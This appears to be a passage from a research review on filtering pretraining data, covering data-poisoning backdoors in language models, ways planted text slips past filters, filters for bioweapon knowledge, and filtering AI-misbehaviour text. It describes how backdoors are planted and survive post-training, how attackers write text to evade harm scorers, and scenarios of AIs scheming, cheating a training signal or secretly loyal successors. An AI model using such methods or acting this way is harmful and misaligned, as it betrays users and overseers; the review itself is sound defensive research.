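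The poisoning rates are shares of training tokens, but they can be converted to token counts because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The table pairs models that received a similar number of planted tokens at rates that differ tenfold. Effects are measured before any post-training, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
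|---|---|---|
| about 0.27 million | 65M at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709M at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| about 0.56 million | 150M at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65M at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709M at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150M at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01%: +18.7 |

The effects within each row are fairly close, so for brand preferences too, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. Model size complicates the comparison, because larger models may learn more from each token, which would hide some of the effect of dilution.

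The experiment by Graf and colleagues is also weak evidence about the effect of a few hundred documents. Even its lowest rate, half a million tokens, is about 10,000 comments at roughly 50 tokens each. These came from only 40 texts per brand pair, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model processed each text about 250 times. Ordinary misses rarely repeat one message that often. Zhang and colleagues also changed models' preferences and factual beliefs without a trigger, but they tested this only at 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens.

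The effects of poisoned pretraining data sometimes survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: the gibberish backdoor, the attack that made the model repeat its private prompt, and the one that changed its beliefs. Safety training overwrote the fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor survived even at a 0.001% poisoning rate.

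Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German backdoor in Pythia by fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers. That training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor could not do the same. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor without targeting it, but that backdoor was planted during fine-tuning, which may embed it less deeply than pretraining does.

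Brand preferences also faded after fine-tuning, most of all in larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. At the lowest rate, the effect in the larger model fell from 11.2 points to 2.3.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agent issue a malicious command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figures for the smaller agents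 were 51.9% and 13.1%.

The difference may arise because clean post-training never includes the trigger, so it cannot correct the model's response to it, whereas a brand preference affects ordinary prompts like those post-training covers. If so, the effects of ordinary missed documents should be more like those brand preferences.

The success of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents depended heavily on the number of poisoned documents. In single runs of the largest model with a rarer trigger, success was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the reversed order of the last two to noise. The lowest rate amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment, but the backdoor worked on only about one prompt in seventy, given 32 attempts at each. Simple backdoors seem to need far fewer documents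 than complex ones that have to last through post-training.

None of these experiments tests ordinary misses, and apparently no other experiment does either. Such a test would require training otherwise identical models with and without a few hundred varied harmful documents of the kind a real filter misses. Work on ordinary text about AI misbehaviour, such as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), compares whole pretraining mixes instead. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect a few hundred scattered misses to install a behaviour.

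### Misses that share a blind spot

However, missed documents often cluster, because a scorer tends to fail on particular kinds of text, such as a language it handles badly, a genre that was rare in its training data, or a format it cannot parse.

Suppose that 2% of the 100,000 harmful documents in the billion-document example are in a language the scorer can't process, and that it catches all the others. Recall is still 98%, with 2,000 misses, but the filter now misses every harmful document in that language. If those documents also have similar content, for example because they come from the same few forums, they begin to resemble planted documents.

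The shared feature might even act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest something similar for models trained on the outputs of several specialised models, where a subject area could be the trigger instead of the name Michael. If a filter removed harmful text in English but left it in another language, the remaining English text would be similar but have neither the harmful behaviour nor the feature. That kind of contrast strengthened the effect in their experiments. The model might then behave badly only in the second language, and safety tests in English would not detect it. Nobody seems to have tested this in pretraining, but missed documents that share a feature could more plausibly change a model than 2,000 unrelated ones could.

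Reader comments are another candidate. Most filters score a page as a whole, so a harmful comment under a harmless article gets roughly the article's score. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. They simulated planted comments on such pages and ran the pages through a standard pipeline of text extraction, language filters and quality filters. They estimate that planted comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in the corpus they used for comparison. Their pipeline had no dedicated harm filter, but one that scores whole documents would have the same weakness.

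They also warn that planted text could more easily saturate a language that has little text online. A scorer has probably been trained on few labelled examples in such a language, so its recall may be lowest where each missed document makes up the largest share of the text. An overall recall figure would not show this, so a developer would have to measure recall separately for each language, genre and format.

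### Text written to pass the filter

The argument from planted documents applies most directly to text written to get past the filter. Such documents can all teach the same thing, without competing text in the training data. Their author also has a reason to make them look harmless, so the filter's recall on ordinary harmful text can't be used to estimate its recall on these documents.

If an attacker plants 1,000 documents, the filter has to remove just over three quarters of them to leave fewer than 250. That seems easier than reaching the 99.75% recall needed in the billion-document example, but the attacker's documents are designed to receive a low score, so the scorer's actual recall on them may be close to zero.

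Zhang and colleagues think a filter for unpredictable text might detect gibberish, and a toxicity filter might detect some of the harmful dialogues. But they expect documents that change a model's beliefs or make it repeat its prompt to get past most filters, because they are ordinary English. Hu and colleagues say the same about some of their own documents, and conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop this kind of attack.

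A threshold low enough to catch such documents would also remove a lot of harmless text, so defences that don't depend on the harm score may be more useful. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also tested whether planted content survives when a language model rewrites web text into training data, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed gibberish and similar patterns but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

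## Filters for hazardous knowledge

Unlike a backdoor, which an attacker plants using documents designed to teach one behaviour, knowledge about pathogens or nerve agents comes from whatever pages happen to state it. The damage from missed documents therefore depends on how many of these pages a model must be trained on to learn a fact.

### How many documents a fact needs

Each time a model trains on a document that states a fact, it becomes slightly more likely to predict the words that state that fact. Later training on unrelated text reverses part of this change. The model retains the fact if it recurs often enough for the gains to exceed the losses, and can use it more flexibly if different documents word it differently.

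There is no established number of repetitions for a real hazardous fact. In the experiment with false facts described above, most of the rise in belief came within the first 100 documents per fact. O'Brien and colleagues have evidence from real papers. They took models pretrained on filtered data and fine-tuned them for two passes on papers about the target subject, including papers that the test's developers had used to write its questions. The models still scored below one pretrained without a filter. (The learning rate was far lower than in pretraining, so each repetition probably had less effect.)

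As a counterexample, Rathi and Radford recall that users could elicit basic French from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French. But French is a skill, and each phrase gives a model practice in the same vocabulary and grammar, whereas a page on making one toxin contains little about making another. A model should therefore learn general laboratory technique, which recurs across many documents, from stray snippets more readily than it learns the details of a particular weapon.

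Suppose m documents in a corpus state a fact and the filter removes a share r of them. Then m × (1 − r) remain. If the model needs k documents to learn the fact, the filter keeps the fact out only if r is above 1 − k/m. The table uses k = 100 only as an illustration.

| Documents that state the fact | Left at 98% recall | Recall needed to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | above 90% |
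| 10,000 | 200 | above 99% |
| 43,000 | 860 | above 99.77% |

A filter with 98% recall would keep a model from learning a fact stated in 1,000 documents, but not one stated in 10,000, because it would miss about 20 documents in the first case and 200 in the second. Facts repeated that often are usually in textbooks, so someone making a weapon hardly needs a model to find them. The obscure details that matter most appear in few documents, so a model is least likely to learn them from the scattered documents a filter misses.

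However, the number of missed documents grows with the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, and Reflection AI trained Beam on about 43 times as many. If the text on a subject grew in proportion, a fact stated in 1,000 documents of the smaller corpus would appear in 43,000 documents of the larger one, and a filter with the same recall would miss 860 of them instead of 20. The number of documents stating an obscure fact probably grows more slowly, because a larger crawl doesn't create new papers about it. Still, a recall that is high enough in a small experiment may be too low for a large training run.

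The calculation also assumes that recall is the same for every fact. Documents about one fact tend to share vocabulary, so a blocklist may catch nearly all of them or very few. Average recall can therefore be 98% even if the blocklist misses most of the documents about some facts.

A single fact is rarely enough to cause harm. If a procedure requires ten facts, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting through the filter, all ten get through about once in a thousand cases. The protection is weaker in practice because a user can look up a missing fact elsewhere.

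### The same filter at different strengths

O'Brien and colleagues designed their filters to remove too much. A term could enter their blocklist if documents on the target subject accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a set of labelled biology papers. As a result, many listed terms were more common in ordinary biology, including "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "memory B cells". Used alone, the blocklist removed any document that contained at least two listed terms.

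O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the filter, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. Its questions cover subjects close to bioweapons, such as viral vectors and the genetic engineering of viruses, but the answers are not themselves dangerous. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a cloze version with 1,076 questions, in which the prompt doesn't list the options and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, corrected for length. Guessing gives 25% on both versions.

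The table shows the results in per cent. "Two-stage" means the blocklist followed by the ModernBERT classifier, at the threshold given. MMLU tests academic knowledge in 57 subjects, PIQA tests physical common sense, and LAMBADA and HellaSwag test how well a model completes text.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of last four |
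|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Two-stage, 0.5 | Two-stage, 0.5 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| Two-stage, 0.0105 | Two-stage, 0.0105 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Two-stage, 0.0105 | Blocklist alone | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| Blocklist alone | Two-stage, 0.0105 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
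| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

The four strictest combinations all brought the cloze score to within two points of chance. Their multiple-choice scores differ by up to 2.8 points, which is too little to rank them, because the standard error of a single score on 868 questions is about 1.6 points and each row appears to come from a single training run.

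The classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 lost little or no protection compared with using only the blocklist, even though it returned about 4 million documents to the midtraining data alone. O'Brien and colleagues chose that threshold because it removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, the threshold would correspond to a 1% probability of harm.

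The average of the four general tests is a poor measure of how much filtering hurt general performance, because it depends mostly on LAMBADA. The best filtered model beats the unfiltered one by 1.8 points on average, and LAMBADA accounts for 1.7 of those. The LAMBADA score also changes for reasons unrelated to filtering, since the unfiltered model's score fell from 63% to 47% during midtraining. MMLU fell by 1.7 or 1.8 points when the midtraining data was filtered with the blocklist alone, and by 0.1 to 1.0 points when it was filtered in two stages.

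### What the permissive threshold left in

The scores for the 0.5 threshold come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation for models released by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. At this threshold, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents. Even so, the model's margin above chance fell by about 60% on the cloze test, from 11.3 points to 4.4, and by 28% on the multiple-choice test, from 18 points to 13.

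Removing a small share of high-scoring documents therefore achieved much of the effect. Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 reduced the cloze margin to 0.7 points. This further 3.6-point drop is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the multiple-choice score moved in the same direction.

If the difference is real, it is useful evidence about misses. In the midtraining data, about 2.6 million documents scored between the two thresholds, and the permissive filter kept all of them, along with an unreported number in the pretraining data. An unknown share of these were true misses. Together, the extra documents added a few points to the score on a test of 1,076 questions, so there is little reason to fear a few thousand unrelated misses in a corpus of this size.

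The effect of a miss's timing is harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues chose a midtraining mix rich in scientific papers, partly to raise WMDP-Bio scores. Midtraining raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 38.3% to 43.0%, but its cloze score stayed at about 36%. Much of the gain may therefore reflect practice with exam-style questions, which the mix also contained. None of the released models combines filtered pretraining with unfiltered midtraining, so there is no direct measure of how much of the removed knowledge midtraining can restore.

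### How far to trust the scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model scored lower on WMDP-Bio because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions along with the biology. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to those documents. Both models gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

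A model can also gain points on a test without learning any facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false details, then added these versions to the midtraining data, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. This didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that sounds like biology helps a model exploit hints in the questions. Some of the score increase from missed documents may have the same cause.

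The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and it scored 52.8%. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 67.3%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4%. A filter would have to keep more hazardous knowledge out of models like those.

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised at how little damage their filters did, and concluded that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". The table supports this for this target and these benchmarks. A developer who can remove 8% of the corpus while losing one or two points on MMLU has little reason to tolerate many misses. But the benchmarks are less informative about specialised biology, where a blocklist of this kind removes the most text.

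Even perfect recall would also give only limited protection. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance, but with the relevant abstract in the prompt they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. If a user can find the right paper, it matters little whether the filter missed it. Filtering protects more against users who don't know what to look for, though a model with a good search tool could help them find it.

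### Anthropic's threshold sweep

Chen and colleagues varied the threshold more systematically. They pretrained models on data filtered at different thresholds and plotted each model's score on weapons-related questions against its score on a harmless subject. For the multiple-choice tests, they used the share of the unfiltered model's margin above chance that remained:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

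At the threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which leaves about 0.67 of it. Each accuracy has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the fall is much larger than the uncertainty. The relative reduction is less certain. If the uncertainties are independent standard errors, it is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

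Across the sweep, filtering did not seem to hurt prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Chen and colleagues selected a threshold of 0.939 as a good compromise. Because chance partly determines which threshold looks best, this one will tend to look slightly better than it would in a repeat experiment. A developer could correct for this by training a fresh pair of models at the chosen threshold.

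On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, including the easily gamed ones, O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filters cut the margin above chance by 42% to 46%. Chen and colleagues reported a cut of about a third, but the two studies differ in their models, filters and range of weapons covered, so the larger cut doesn't show that the blocklist is a better scorer.

### Why the best scorer made a poor filter

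As described earlier, adding the prompted large model to the small fine-tuned one eliminated the filter's benefit, even though the prompted model had done best on synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues offered some explanations, but the way they combined the scorers may also have contributed.

The prompted model took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so it apparently reviewed only the documents the small model had flagged. At a given threshold for the small model, this second stage could add misses but not recover any, however well it recognised harm. Chen and colleagues also combined the small model with a list of dangerous substances and similar names. A flag from either was enough to remove a document, so including the list could only increase removals. This combination worked about as well as the small model alone.

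The synthetic test may also have made the prompted model look better than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the harmless test documents and scored the full set, and a version of it without safety training wrote the harmful ones. All the documents were direct answers to exam questions. On the web, the same facts might appear in the methods section of a paper with a harmless purpose, and a scorer that follows a written description of forbidden content could reasonably let such a paper through.

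Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged documents from the real corpus and found that they matched the intended target. Like the audit by Minder and colleagues, this checks precision but doesn't estimate how many documents the filter missed.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford studied hazardous passages inside otherwise acceptable documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and treated biology as the related subject that filtering should preserve.

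Scoring tokens requires token-level labels, which are hard to produce by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often name. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with weaker signs of medical content, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels to score the corpus.

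That token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, and their document classifier had 0.941. The two used different labels, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But here too the classifier with the higher F1 produced the weaker filter, presumably because the document classifier left in medical sentences on pages about other subjects.

Rathi and Radford used models of 521 million parameters for the sweep from 3% to 50% of tokens removed, in which token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. For the larger comparison, they used the threshold with the best F1 score. They measured the compute slowdown by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for removing medical tokens and about 30-fold for removing documents.

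These ratios look smaller when converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the model, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. With a slowdown of 30, the filtered model understands medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 20 million parameters. The smallest model they trained had 61 million, which suggests that the 7,000 comes from extrapolating the unfiltered trend below that size, so the exact number deserves little weight.

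Prediction loss also exaggerates the difference between the methods, because token filtering keeps the model from being trained on the predictions that the loss measures. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, and they also tested the largest models on medical exam questions. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two sets of questions, although token filtering was somewhat more effective on one. The passages left in by document filtering improved the model's predictions of medical text much more than its exam results.

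### Weak scorers and low thresholds

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets a low threshold and trains a large enough model. A low threshold removes nearly all the hazardous text and much of the related harmless text, but a large model can learn the harmless subject from the harmless text that remains.

They tested this on models of up to 521 million parameters by excluding progressively more tokens from the training loss while keeping them as context. With lower thresholds, larger models did come closer to combining poor medical ability with good general ability. But lower thresholds also worsened performance in every area at any given model size, so the developer needs more compute to make up for the lost text.

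Rathi and Radford ran this sweep with their best classifier, however. Applying the result to a poor classifier assumes that it still ranks hazardous text above most harmless text. A classifier with a blind spot may score some hazardous documents as low as recipes or football reports, and no practical threshold would catch those documents. When they flipped labels at random to simulate errors, even small error rates made filtering much less effective.

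There is direct evidence that rough labels can be enough to train a filter. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. In another test, a small classifier labelled examples to train a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the small one at the token level but did worse than it at the document level. This suggests that a developer short of expert labels would do better to score tokens rather than whole documents.

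### Larger models

The argument for low thresholds depends on large models learning harmless subjects from little text. But the same ability could help them learn hazardous subjects from the text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they note that this trend could reverse once models are capable enough to learn from the few samples that remain.

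Their results count against this within the range they tested. The largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, so at the same threshold it processed about 30 times as many missed tokens, yet the slowdown increased. If the number of misses alone determined what a model learned, as it nearly does for backdoors, filtering should have become less effective.

But a slowdown only compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The filtered models still improved on medical text as they grew, though more slowly. For weapons, the absolute level of ability matters more, because a filtered model could be far behind the unfiltered one and still be capable enough to help someone. A developer would therefore need to test whether a filtered model crosses a fixed level of dangerous ability, as well as how far it falls short of the unfiltered one.

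No published comparison of filtered and unfiltered models appears to have tested this above the 6.9 billion parameters that O'Brien and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues describe their models only as medium-sized. Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters, but cost is an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a $476,000 computing contract to pretrain their models on only 550 billion tokens.

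## Filters for dispositions

Almost any capable model is able to deceive, flatter or insult, and training only changes how likely it is to do so. A filter for dispositions therefore has to make these behaviors less likely, whereas a filter for dangerous knowledge can stop a model from revealing a synthesis route by keeping it from learning the route. The documents that make these behaviors more likely need not contain any dangerous fact.

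### How text changes what a model expects

How a pretrained model continues a text depends on who seems to be speaking. An insult is more likely to come next in a hostile forum thread than in a medical leaflet. Training on more hostile threads makes the model better at continuing such threads, and may also make it more likely to produce insults when the speaker is unclear.

The same applies when the speaker is an AI. Suppose a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant" and then describes the operators' plan to shut the assistant down. If the AI resists in most of the training data's stories, essays and forum posts about such situations, resistance becomes the more likely continuation.

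Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research ran the main experiment on this question, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They call the resulting mix of likely good and bad behaviour the model's alignment prior. They call the feared outcome self-fulfilling misalignment, in which text predicting that AI systems will misbehave helps make them misbehave.

Research at Anthropic supports the idea that expectations matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became broadly misaligned after it learned to cheat on its training signal. Training on documents that broke the link between cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the broader misalignment, apparently by changing what cheating implies about the AI that cheats.

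### Bad behaviour described but not endorsed

For toxic text, Mendu and colleagues could make a workable distinction between pages that express hatred and pages that report it. That distinction is less useful for text about AI. Safety researchers who write about a model that deceived its testers condemn the deception, but their paper still adds another example of a deceptive AI to the corpus. So does a news report about the paper, or a novel in which a ship's computer kills the crew.

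Some text about bad behaviour may help. Many of the positive documents that Tice and colleagues wrote for their experiment describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. These documents share most of their vocabulary with stories in which the AI takes the action, so a keyword filter could hardly tell them apart.

Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by removing nearly all discussion of AI. Their blocklist flags any document that contains one of 221 terms, including fictional AIs, AI companies and technical vocabulary. It also flags any document that combines one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with one of 336 other terms, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". A page about a school robotics club and its goals would match. A page about electrical transformers presumably would too, because "transformer" is also the name of the design behind most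 language models.

The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues' examples of removed documents include a news item about a university discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that speculates about war between two human-like species and advertises a networking course.

Tice and colleagues designed their list to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AIs or similar beings in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. They knowingly gave up precision for recall, and they consider the method unsuitable for production training. Those 230 documents are weak evidence about recall on the rest of the web because they guided the list's design.

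### The pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered model, they replaced the removed documents by repeating others from the filtered corpus. For other models, they added synthetic documents (about 1% of the tokens) in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts badly (negative documents) or well (positive documents).

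They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote about 2,800 negative and 2,800 positive documents. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends to new situations.

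The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before any post-training. "Final stage" means an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Unfiltered, negative documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Unfiltered, negative documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 |
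| Unfiltered, negative documents in final stage only | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Unfiltered, positive documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Unfiltered, positive documents in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Unfiltered, positive documents in final stage only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Filtered, positive documents throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Filtered, positive documents in midtraining only | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Filtered, positive documents in final stage only | 2.8 | 1.5 |

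Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article scenarios and 18 on the textbook ones. On this test, the AI-related text in an ordinary corpus seems to do more harm than good. But the filter removed neutral text, hostile text and pages it caught by accident, so the result doesn't show which documents had raised the rate.

Negative documents spread throughout training had a small effect that did not extend to the textbook scenarios. Adding a tenth as many only in midtraining raised the rate of misaligned answers by more than 20 points on both sets. Tice and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The model trained on negative documents from the start continued to see them in midtraining, at the same share of the data, yet its rate dropped sharply during the first 2,000 steps.

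### What the scenarios measure

Guessing would produce 50% misaligned answers. The unfiltered model's 45% was close to that, and the 51% from the model with negative documents throughout can't be distinguished from guessing. Only the late additions produced a clear preference for the misaligned option.

Position bias complicates the comparison between the unfiltered model's 45% and the filtered model's 31%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. Tice and colleagues presented each scenario in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favouring either option but pulls the score towards 50%. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect more consistent answers from the filtered model rather than a better disposition.

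A personality test gave the opposite result. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it was trained on too little text about AI to predict how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved towards chance. The same filter can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the test.

The large effect of the positive documents should also be discounted somewhat, because they were written to match the article scenarios. The textbook results show that the effect extends to new scenarios, but these had the same format and came from the same model. Two collections of fiction about virtuous AIs and similar characters worked much less well. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be mainly because the targeted documents resembled the test.

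They also checked that the options were labelled correctly. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The labels are evidently correct, but the right answers are also obvious to a capable model. A two-option question can't show how a model would behave during a long task with real tools. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so an unknown part of the differences between rows is due to chance.

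### Whether filtering adds anything to positive documents

Filtering lowered the misaligned rate on the article scenarios from 9.2% to 4.2% when training included positive documents throughout. That is a drop of 5 points, compared with 14 when filtering was used alone. The filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one when positive documents appeared only in the final stage. After identical post-training, the differences largely disappeared. Tice and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not justify the complexity of filtering a large corpus or the risk of losing useful data.

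Their results support the first half of that judgement better than the second. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven capability tests after post-training, against 49% for the unfiltered one. Positive documents throughout training brought the average down to 45%. These are single runs, but they give no sign that the filter was the more damaging of the two. (Broad tests like these could easily overlook gaps in what the model knows about AI, robotics or software.)

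The gain also looks larger as a proportion than in percentage points. A fall from 9.2% to 4.2% is only five points, but it removes more than half of the remaining misaligned answers, a larger proportion than filtering removed on its own. Halving even a low failure rate is useful to a developer whose model will make millions of decisions. But when the rate on a simple test is already low, a difference of a few points may mean little.

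Another reason to filter is that positive documents cover only the situations someone thought to write about. The weak results from general fiction suggest that good examples in one setting may not generalise far. Tice and colleagues accept that developers may need to remove especially harmful examples to guard against kinds of misbehaviour that neither positive documents nor post-training addresses.

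They also give an example in which the concern is what the model knows. Detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. Adding stories about honest AIs would not remove that information. The example resembles Chen and colleagues' proposal to remove research on how a model could scheme.

These arguments favour a much narrower filter than the one Tice and colleagues tested. A filter that removed only technical accounts of monitoring and evasion would target recognisable documents and leave most writing about AI in the corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest combining selective filtering with positive documents, and rewriting natural accounts of misalignment to give them a more helpful context. Nobody appears to have tested that combination.

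### Image models with a known share of unsafe data

We can't tell from these models what happens as a filter removes more of its target, because nobody knows what share of the unfiltered and filtered corpora was harmful AI text. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) controlled the harmful share directly in *No Safe Dose*, but they studied models that generate images from text prompts.

They used a classifier to label 7.94 million training images for content such as violence, nudity and self-harm, and it marked 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on versions of the dataset with different shares of unsafe images. Each model generated images for 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, written to elicit unsafe images. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the classifier labeled unsafe.

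| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 29.2 | 0.5 |

The curve is steepest near zero. Each additional percentage point of unsafe images added about 3.4 points of unsafe output up to a share of 1.2%, but only about 0.2 points between 5% and 9.6%. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% would therefore achieve little, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero would provide about two fifths of the total reduction.

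The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million instead of the large dataset, their share rose from 1.2% to 9.6% and unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. That was about the same as for the large dataset with a 9.6% share. A dataset of one million with a 1.2% share, or 12,000 unsafe images, gave 21.5%, not significantly different from the large dataset with that share.

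These models all trained for the same number of steps, so models with smaller datasets processed each image more often. To separate share from total exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with a 0.6% share for twice as long. The longer training barely changed unsafe output, from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share without extra training added 1.6 points.

Even with no images classified as unsafe in the data, the model produced unsafe output for about one prompt in six. Missed images explain only part of this. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different classifiers all considered safe, they discarded another 14.7% of the dataset, but the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. Replacing the synthetic training images with real photographs from the web, filtered by the original classifier, raised the rate to 23.1%. Replacing the component that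 interprets the prompt with one trained for safety lowered it to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues believe the model can assemble an unsafe image from parts it learned from safe ones.

### How far the image results apply to language

Language models probably have a similar floor. A corpus with no deceptive AIs would still contain novels, court reports and histories full of deceptive people, and a model could apply what it learned from them to an AI character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the filtered model gave misaligned answers 31% of the time, which fits this idea, although guessing and missed documents could also explain it.

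The shape of the curve is less likely to carry over. Unsafe training images made the model more likely to produce unsafe images on request but had no effect under harmless prompts, which looks more like a gain in ability than a change in disposition. The results by category also suggest this. The training data had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, where the model has to learn what something looks like, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with it. *No Safe Dose* may therefore be a better guide to filtering explicit material than to filtering text about scheming AIs.

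### Lower doses in language models

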